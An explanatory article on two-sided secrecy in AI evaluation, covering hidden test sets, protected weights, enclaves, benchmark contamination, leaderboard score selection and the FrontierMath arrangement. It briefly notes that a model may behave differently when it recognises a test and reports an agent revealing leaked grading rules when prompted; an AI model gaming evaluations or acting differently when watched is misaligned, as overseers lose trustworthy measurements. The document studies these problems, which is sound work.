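# Two-sided secrecy in AI model evaluation: hidden tests and hidden weights

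## Why the evaluator and the developer each have something to hide

Two-sided secrecy is a way of testing an AI model in which neither party shows the other its most valuable asset. The developer, the organisation that owns the model, keeps the model's weights from the evaluator, the outside organisation that runs the test. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and the code to run them can use the model. The evaluator keeps a hidden test set from the developer, made up of questions and any answers or grading rules.

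The problem arises with proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights secret. If the weights are public, as with Meta's Llama 2, an evaluator can download them and run the test on its own computers, where nobody else sees the questions. With a proprietary model, either the evaluator has usually had to reveal the test or the developer has had to reveal the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to avoid that choice with one of its Gemini models.

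The term "double-blind" comes from medicine, where it usually means that neither the patients nor the researchers know who got the drug and who got the placebo. In double-blind AI evaluation, the evaluator knows which model it is testing and the developer knows who is testing it, but the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the tests. This doesn't prevent the bias that medical blinding is meant to prevent, because a grader who expects a particular model to do badly can still mark it harshly.

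### What the developer protects

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain what each side wants to keep private and why. Developers want to protect their weights from theft. In early 2025, the three researchers put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the product of that spending for almost nothing. Governments and developers also treat stolen weights as a security risk, since a thief could use the model to cause harm.

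Developers also keep a model's architecture secret, including the kinds of layers it has, their number and size, and how they connect. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns a good design trick saves a significant amount of money. Training methods are valuable for the same reason, and so are sampling procedures, the ways a system uses extra computation to produce an answer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) adds the inference code, the software that runs the weights on a prompt, to the list of secrets.

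Some of these secrets can leak through a model's outputs. Evaluators want to see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, because these make results statistically more precise at lower cost. But researchers have shown that such outputs can reveal a model's hidden dimension, a basic measurement of its architecture.

Some of the developer's reasons for secrecy do not deserve an evaluator's respect. Bucknall and colleagues point out that secrecy about training data can shield a developer from copyright claims, and that vagueness about versions would let it submit one model for testing and sell another. An evaluator needs to know which version it tested. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would place little burden on the developer and reveal nothing about how the model works.

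### What the evaluator protects

The most familiar reason for hiding a test is to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or close variants appear in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall, so its score is a poor measure of how it would handle new questions. A single leak can ruin a set of questions that took an evaluator months to write.

A test of whether a model would help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may contain details that are dangerous to circulate, and a government evaluator may draw on classified material. One of the 2026 Gemini evaluations used prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks and self-harm, from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Secret questions can also belong to someone other than the evaluator or the developer. In this case,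 MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body, owned the questions, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the test.

Evaluators also have a commercial reason to keep their tests secret. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that auditors could more easily operate as private businesses if they could treat their prompts as intellectual property. An auditor has little left to sell if every client knows its test after one use.

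Evaluators may also want to hide how they score, even when the developer never sees the questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier judged on its true positive rate, the share of real cases that it catches. A developer who knows this can raise that rate at the expense of other measures. A classifier that flags everything, for example, catches every real case but is useless. They also draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the US federal emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Outside the test, the emission controls underperformed. Volkswagen could write that software because it knew the test procedure in detail. Gaming a test would be easier for AI developers, since they usually know when it is taking place and control the system throughout.

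Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to the evaluator's secrecy. The first is that outsiders cannot check the quality of a test they cannot see. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that the degree of secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. This seems only a partial answer, because an accredited organisation can still write a bad test. The second objection is that developers know their models best and could help. After an audit by ARC, the group now called METR, staff at the AI company Anthropic wrote that they could have made it more successful had they known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept the point but would rather give evaluators more information about the model than give developers more information about the test. The evaluator may then have to rediscover things the developer already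 knew, which they think may be a fair trade for independence.

### The bind

Suppose a government institute has written 1,000 unpublished questions about cyberattacks and wants to know how a proprietary model does on them.

The easy way to run the test is through the developer's API (application programming interface), the service through which customers send prompts to a model running on the developer's machines. The weights stay on those machines, but all 1,000 questions arrive there in readable form. The developer can promise not to log them, and Isaac and colleagues say that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outside tests confidential. But that is a developer's view, and the institute has no way to check. The questions could also leak by accident, if a log containing them ended up in a later training run. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract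 puzzles, kept a separate "semi-private" set for models behind commercial APIs. They tested OpenAI's o3 on that set and held back the fully private one.

The institute could instead ask for the weights and run the test on its own computers. This would keep the questions secret, but it would put the developer's whole investment on someone else's computers. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights for the purpose of protecting a benchmark. They report that some evaluators get direct access to weights for other work, such as examining a model's internal activations, but most of these evaluators have deep ties to the developer, such as working as its employees. An institute that wants to look independent may not want such ties.

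In practice, the evaluator has tended to give way. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, outside evaluations rested on voluntary agreements, and a developer who disliked the terms could refuse. They also warn that a badly drafted legal duty to submit to testing could give evaluators the upper hand and put the weights at risk.

They define the conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator requires from the developer. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem. Define P_E and R_M in the same way, with the roles exchanged. If P_E and R_M overlap as well, the problem is mutual.

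The second overlap exists because the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and not, say, trying to extract the model. The direct way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator sends, which means seeing the test questions, even though the developer doesn't need to read them to have its model tested.

### The goal, stated formally

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a paper from Microsoft Research India on what they call private benchmarking, supply a compact notation for what both sides want. Write M for the model's architecture and w for its weights, so that M(w, x) is the model's output on input x. The test consists of questions x_1, ..., x_t and labels l_1, ..., l_t, which are the correct answers. Each question then gets a mark:

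z_i = 1 if M(w, x_i) = l_i, and z_i = 0 otherwise.

The result is the share of questions that the model gets right:

accuracy = (z_1 + z_2 + ... + z_t) / t.

If the model misses only the second of four questions, the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the accuracy is 0.75. Checking for an exact match suits multiple-choice questions. A test of harmful outputs has no single correct string to match, so a grading rule or a human judge has to supply the mark, as AVERI's staff did for their Gemini evaluation. In either case, the parties want a number that depends on both w and x, without the developer learning x or the evaluator learning w.

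If a perfectly honest intermediary existed, this would be easy. The developer would hand over w, and M too if the architecture is secret, and the evaluator would hand over the questions and labels. The intermediary would run the model, compute the accuracy, report it only to the agreed recipients, and forget everything else. Cryptographers judge real protocols against an imaginary intermediary like this. Roughly, a protocol is secure if an attacker learns nothing from it that they could not have worked out from dealing with the intermediary. Later sections compare every scheme with this ideal.

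Even an ideal intermediary releases whatever the parties agreed on, so a careless agreement can give the secrets away. For example, if the agreement lets the developer see the model's full answers, many of the questions will be easy to guess. And even if the intermediary computes the result honestly, it cannot tell whether w belongs to the model that the developer sells, or whether the questions are any good.

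No such intermediary exists, so every practical scheme needs a substitute. The simplest is a real third party that both sides trust, working under contract and custody arrangements covered in a separate section. The 2026 pilots used an enclave, a protected area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. An enclave is useful only if both parties know what software it is running, so before sending in its secret, each party checks an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the software the enclave has loaded.

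A commitment is a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Rajore and colleagues compare it to a locked box, because the recipient cannot look inside and the sender cannot change the contents after handing it over. An evaluator who commits to its questions in advance cannot swap them later without being detected.

The two parties can also do without the intermediary and compute the result jointly using cryptography. The usual methods assume that both sides know the architecture M, so they hide less than an enclave can.

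### Structured transparency

The idea behind the pilots, structured transparency, predates the current worry about benchmarks. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) discusses it for sensitive information in general, from medical records to smart electricity meters. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, since it lets the public learn the count without revealing how each person voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without revealing what is inside.

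The framework explains why the institute with its 1,000 questions is stuck. Trask and colleagues describe a copy problem, in which someone who receives information can technically do anything with it, restrained only by law or social pressure. This problem arises with both the API and the handover of weights. They also describe a bundling problem, in which a single fact is hard to share or verify without many others. A bartender who checks the date of birth on a driver's licence also sees the holder's address. Similarly, an evaluator who wants one accuracy figure can't get it unless either the test or the model is disclosed too. A trusted overseer can get around both problems, but would then know more than anyone else and would also need oversight.

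The 2020 paper breaks the task into five parts and illustrates each using the example of a posted letter. The right-hand column below applies the same five parts to a model evaluation.

| Part | In a letter | In a model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The developer cannot read the questions, and the evaluator cannot read the weights |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the text | Nobody can work back from the score to the questions or weights |
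| Input verification | The signature | The weights and questions are the ones the parties said they would supply |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The score comes from running that model on that test |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination only the recipient knows | Nothing runs, and no result leaves, without the approval of both parties |

Privacy and verification conflict because people usually check something by looking at it. Trask and colleagues argued that newer techniques, including enclaves and cryptographic proofs, could reduce this conflict by letting an auditor confirm a property of data without seeing the data.

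Several of the 2020 authors were affiliated with OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017 that has spent years turning the framework into software called PySyft. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* traces the work from the 2020 framework through a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to the Gemini evaluations. Beers and Toner described the 2024 trial's aim as "mutual secrecy", though its model and questions were public stand-ins.

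In 2020, Trask and colleagues warned that the framework's tools enforce whatever flow of information their designers choose, and that the people with the power to choose may want something different from everyone else affected. In a model evaluation, the developer and the evaluator write the rules, including who gets to see the score.

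## How test questions leak and how scores are gamed

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Many benchmarks are on the public web, and developers gather much of their training text with automated crawlers, which copy test questions along with everything else. Some benchmark makers put their files behind a password, which keeps crawlers out, but Rajore and colleagues point out that someone may have posted a copy elsewhere.

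A leaked copy can inflate a model's score without matching the test word for word. Rajore and colleagues give the example of XNLI and MLQA, two multilingual benchmarks translated from English. A model that has learned the English answers may be able to give them in Hindi, even if the Hindi version never appeared in its training data. In the other direction, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which further training on translations of English benchmarks raised a model's scores on the English originals. Developers who clean their training data often search it for strings that match the test, but this misses translations and many paraphrases.

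Developers also train on benchmark material on purpose, and some of this is legitimate. Many benchmarks include a training split that developers may use and a test split reserved for evaluation. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI disclosed training GPT-4 on the training splits of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The paper also discusses Aquila2, a model whose training data accidentally included the whole GSM8K test split. Someone who saw only the score could not tell whether this was an accident or fraud.

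Leaked test questions can now help a model that was never trained on them. Schaeffer and colleagues note that an agent with web access can find a benchmark's questions and answers online while taking the test.

### Earlier evaluations as a source of leaks

An evaluator can contaminate a model by testing it. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, call this indirect data leaking and tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They searched for papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that evaluated either model. They found 255, of which 212 were relevant, and then checked how each team had accessed the model. OpenAI's policy said that it might train on what people typed into ChatGPT, but not on what customers sent through its API, so they counted only use of the ChatGPT web interface as a leak.

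Ninety papers, about 42% of the 212, had used the web interface. For each one, Balloccu and colleagues worked out which datasets the researchers had entered and how much of each. If a paper didn't mention sampling, they assumed the researchers had entered the whole dataset. If several papers had used the same dataset, they counted only the largest leak. The total came to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

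This total measures what OpenAI could have trained on, and the whole-dataset assumption may overstate it. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the data, if any, went into a later model. But Balloccu and colleagues argue that chat logs are more worrying than web pages. Logs are harder to filter, because researchers wrap each question in instructions and sometimes alter it. The instructions also explain how to do the task, which probably makes the logs better training material, even without the answers.

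Most of the papers that leaked test questions date from before OpenAI opened the API in March 2023, and use of the web interface fell quickly afterwards. An API with a no-training policy prevents this kind of leak only if the developer follows the policy.

### How much leaked questions raise a score

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to contaminate a model on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test into the training text. The test has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the copies replaced ordinary text and didn't lengthen the training. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

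With up to 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of the clean models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and separately changed the numbers but kept the wording. In both cases, scores fell to practically zero, no better than those of the clean models. The contaminated models had memorised text without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere. Altered copies did help in the translation experiment, so this total collapse may not happen with every kind of model.

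A more sensitive measure, cross-entropy loss, detected contamination from far fewer copies of the test. It measures how badly a model predicts the reference solutions, token by token. From the clean models, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that the lowest loss achievable with unlimited computing power was 3.594. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. At 316 copies, the estimated minimum was 0.0347. These estimates extrapolate from very small models to unlimited computing power, so they are better evidence that a single copy has a detectable effect than of how large that effect is.

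Memorised solutions were also fragile, because a model has to reproduce a long string without a mistake. If it gets each token right with probability 0.99, it completes a 100-token solution with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, therefore cut scores by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination, but only by a factor of about 2 at 10 copies or fewer. This fragility does little to protect multiple-choice tests, because their answers are only a few tokens long.

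More training on fresh text diluted the effect, which matters for frontier models because they are trained on far more text than these were. The uncontaminated models could also solve hardly any MATH problems, so the results can't show how much contamination adds to the score of a model that can already solve most of them.

In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*) studied four public base models, which have been through the main stage of training but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next questions of the same test in order, with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it also reproduced the test's misspelling "examble".

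Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any options and the reference answer. They then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
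| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the 16.6 points it loses are not an estimate of how much its score was inflated. Its HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66, and it could surely have solved more than 4% of those problems unaided. The count also misses any paraphrased copies the model saw, which would make the loss too small.

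Qin and colleagues also found traces of leaked grading rules in a finished agent, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents, requires a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but specifies no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges that the grading tests check. By an automatic judge's count, it stated apparent hidden rules during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Terminal-Bench hides its grading rules from the agent during the task, which is much weaker protection than hiding them from the developer.

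Models seem less likely to have memorised new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes FLAME, which generates new problems from existing source material. Its developers tested for memorisation by asking models to fill in hidden parts of a problem that they should not be able to work out from the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much less often on the new problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some correctly, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern.

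### Why checking afterwards is unreliable

If outsiders could reliably detect contamination, evaluators would have less need for secrecy. Xu and colleagues tried to detect it in 31 models in 2024. They had ChatGPT paraphrase GSM8K and MATH, then compared how well each model predicted the original text and the paraphrases. One of their measures was the share of five-token sequences that a model completed exactly. If M_ori is the result on the original and M_ref the result on the paraphrases, the relative drop is

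δ = (M_ori − M_ref) / M_ori.

In their example, a model completes 38.47% of the sequences in the original and 21.52% in the paraphrases, so δ, the relative drop, is about 44%. They calculated δ for the training and test splits and subtracted the test value from the training value. A large positive difference suggests that the model was trained on the training split, and a clearly negative one suggests that it was trained on the test split.

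Xu and colleagues found that about half of the 31 models they tested may have learned from benchmark training data. Trask and colleagues cite this as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, which is a little misleading because the finding mainly concerns training data, which developers are allowed to use. Xu and colleagues also found some possible leaks of test data. For example, Qwen-1.8B correctly completed every sampled sequence in 25 MATH test problems.

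The method can miss a model trained on both splits, because δ is then high for both and the difference is close to zero, as it is for a clean model. Counting exact completions can catch some of these cases, but it failed on Aquila2, which was already known to have been exposed to the GSM8K test split. Where the original text has "####", the model wrote "The answer is", probably because its developers had reformatted the data. Xu and colleagues found no universal threshold for δ, since δ depends on a model's size and training. Developers of proprietary models often withhold the probabilities that some of these measures need.

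Another common check compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. If the model does worse on the newer questions, people often infer that it had memorised the older ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers that had appeared over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoff dates. But when Zhang and colleagues blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers, accuracy after the cutoff fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points for the three models they tried. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B fell from 48.1% to 42.9%. A known decline on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, also disappeared when they had a model rewrite the problems. Similar scores before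 and after the cutoff are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the material.

Some apparent leaks are false alarms. All four base models in Qin and colleagues' study appeared to leak 12% to 15% of WinoGrande, a benchmark made of paired sentences that differ by one word. The researchers discounted the result because a model that sees one sentence of a pair can write the other without having seen it before.

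Developers can also make contamination harder to detect, intentionally or not. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some proprietary systems block outputs that overlap heavily with their training data, which hides the most direct evidence. If a model reproduces a benchmark, misspellings included, it was almost certainly trained on it. Failure to reproduce the benchmark is weaker evidence of the opposite, because the model may have been trained on a paraphrase or a filter may be blocking the output. Since contamination is much easier to confirm than to rule out, there is a good argument for preventing it.

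### Gaming without seeing the questions

A developer can also raise its score without seeing the questions, as long as it knows roughly what they are like. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing". The developer might train on invented examples that resemble the test, tune the model to the answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on leaderboards.

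One way to look for tuning to a benchmark is to change its tasks slightly. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. A model that had memorised the original solutions would also score lower on the altered tasks, so the comparison can't separate tuning from leakage.

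Secrecy helps against tuning only if it covers the test's format and subject as well as its questions. That is hard to keep up, because a score means little to readers who don't know what the test measures.

A developer can also choose which scores to publish. The best-known example involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. Users keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise.

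*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the Arena without publishing all their scores. In a sample of votes collected between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private variants to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

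"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment in which Cohere's models were submitted to Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The Arena also gives developers useful training data, because a company that serves its own model through an API receives every prompt that Arena users send to the model. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena's organisers replied that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

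### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits k equally good variants of a model to a test of 1,000 questions. Each variant would get 70% right if the supply of questions were unlimited. On any particular 1,000 questions, chance moves the score up or down, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 0.0145,

or 1.45 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the expected result is 70 + 1.45 × c_k, where c_k is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution.

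| Variants tested (k) | c_k | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 70.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 72.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 72.9% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 73.3% |

If the variants' errors are independent, the developer gains almost three points by picking the best of 27 variants, without improving anything. But variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, which makes the gain smaller. If they share three quarters of the variance, the gain halves, and the best of 27 scores about 71.4%. If some variants really are better than others, the gain grows, and part of it is genuine.

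The organisers accept that selection has an effect but dispute its size. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* criticises a simulation that Singh and colleagues used to estimate the gain, because its result depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. This criticism seems fair. Singh and colleagues also put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants but about 50 for 20, which is inconsistent because the gain can only rise with the number of variants. LMArena puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points by the formula above.

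LMArena also argues, correctly, that the gap between the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. But a developer who can choose which score to publish can benefit from that noise by publishing the higher one.

LMArena defends its testing policy as fair, saying that it has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It had earlier said on social media that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this skipped the main problem, since a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. LMArena has since promised to mark some scores as "provisional". If a company has tested more than 10 models in parallel before a release, the label will stay until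 the released model has collected 2,000 new votes.

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from picking the variant Arena voters like best, because that variant keeps winning. LMArena considers this kind of selection good because it helps companies find their best models, while Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting to the Arena. Which view is right depends on how well Arena votes predict performance elsewhere.

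The same arithmetic applies to a hidden test. Under two-sided secrecy, a developer could submit 27 variants without seeing a question and still publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. An evaluator could also retest the top-scoring variant on new questions, and in the example above its expected score would fall back to 70%.

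### Which problems hiding the questions solves

The table assumes that the evaluator keeps the questions secret from the developer, which was not fully true of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark discussed in the next section.

| Problem | Effect of hiding the questions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers copy the test from the web | Solves it | There is no public copy |
| Translated or paraphrased copies enter the training data | Reduces it | A wholly new test has no such copies, but a test adapted from a public one may |
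| The developer trains on the test | Solves it | The developer doesn't have the questions |
| Logs of earlier evaluations enter the training data | Solves it if the questions stay hidden during the run | An ordinary API delivers them to the developer in readable form |
| An agent looks up the answers during the test | Reduces it | The test is not online, but its source material may be |
| The developer tunes the model to the test's format and subject | Reduces it | The evaluator usually has to describe the test in public |
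| The developer publishes the best of many scores | Leaves it untouched | Selection requires only the scores |
| The developer learns about the test from repeated scores | Leaves it untouched | Each score carries some information about the answers |
| The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Leaves it untouched | The model still has to read the questions |

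## Keeping both secrets by contract, custody and escrow

An evaluator testing a proprietary model today will most likely send the questions over the developer's API and rely on a contract to keep them secret. Alternatively, the model can run on a competition host's machine, a custodian can hold both the questions and the weights, or the evaluator can work inside the developer's organization. All of these arrangements depend on people keeping their word, so it matters how a breach would be discovered.

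### Hidden questions sent over an API

The strictest common term is zero data retention, under which the developer processes each prompt, returns an answer and stores neither. A no-training term is weaker because it lets the developer keep the prompts but not train on them. Under either term, the developer keeps the weights and has the questions for at least as long as it takes to answer them.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider whose models it tests, but accepts that some of the semi-private tasks it sends over APIs may leak over time. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 of these tasks and 120 fully private ones, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize also turns off web search during tests because a model's search queries could leak the tasks onto the web. A company that manipulates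 its results can lose its scores and face a permanent ban.

To spot leaks, ARC Prize tracks the gap between a model's scores on public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a model becomes good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions for ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within three percentage points of each other. This check catches a model that has overfitted to the public tasks, but could miss one trained on both sets.

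ARC Prize caps each run at $10,000, so the expense is modest. The larger burden is probably writing a new version of the benchmark roughly every year to replace tasks that too many companies' servers have processed.

A developer can also change its terms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators ran only part of their tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, withholding their proprietary prompts because of a new data retention policy.

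MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool for AILuminate, its benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazard categories. Developers can request the whole practice set, and a tenth of it is public. The official set, which determines the grade, stays confidential. Outsiders can therefore judge from the practice prompts what kind of test it is, without seeing the official ones.

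The random split also helps to detect overfitting. A model that hasn't been tuned to the practice prompts should give unacceptable answers about equally often on both sets. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 12,000) ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 percentage points, so a gap of 0.3 points would already be suspicious. The real error is somewhat larger, because some prompts are variants of one another. If the official set leaked as well, this gap could disappear. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and monitor for signs of overfitting.

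MLCommons also hides the grader, which is a group of AI models. It doesn't disclose which models they are or how it combines their ratings. A developer who had the grader could use it to block every answer it would mark down.

Even so, MLCommons is not the only party that has seen the prompts, since three outside suppliers wrote most of them. The suppliers had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any of the text. If a supplier used a commercial chatbot for this, that text passed through the chatbot developer's servers before the test existed.

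MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a model to selectively refuse the listed topics. If they advertise a result, they must keep the weights, system prompt and safety features that MLCommons tested. It checks compliance through technical measures and the developers' own declarations. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath was a hidden test that one developer could see. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email them or put them on shared online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25% on the test. Around the same time, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support.

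The following month, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to this. Its author had heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers, and believed that many contributors did not know about the funding.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed most of this. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

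Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the LessWrong post, saying the group had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. The contract had prevented it from naming its funder. But Epoch AI's later statement says the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It told only some of them, so the contract partly explains what it withheld, but not fully.

Besiroglu also said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. Other commenters urged Epoch AI to get this in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, because it was unclear how anyone could check it and people often don't notice what they are training on.

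The promise not to train on the problems was also narrow. A company with the questions and answers can test many small models and intermediate versions, then keep whichever changes raise the score. Choosing changes this way shapes development and raises the final score, even if the company never trains on the questions. Several commenters worried about this more than about training. Nobody in the discussion showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

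That test required a holdout set. At Epoch AI, Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Glazer said the team was still developing it. Epoch AI stated that it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, argued that the test should use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He seems right, because even though withholding the solutions stops a model from memorising them, a developer who has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them or train on similar ones.

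The arrangement later became somewhat stricter. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see in 2026, including for Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. It also reports GPT-5.4 Pro's score on each part.

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | What OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | Questions and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Questions only | 42% |
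| Tier 4 | 28 | Questions and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Neither | 55% |

Comparing these scores is the main way for an outsider to notice a breach, and it is not very sensitive. In Tiers 1–3, the model did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Its overall score was about 50%, so the standard error of that difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076,

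or 7.6 points. The gap would have to reach about 15 points to pass the usual 5% test of significance. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

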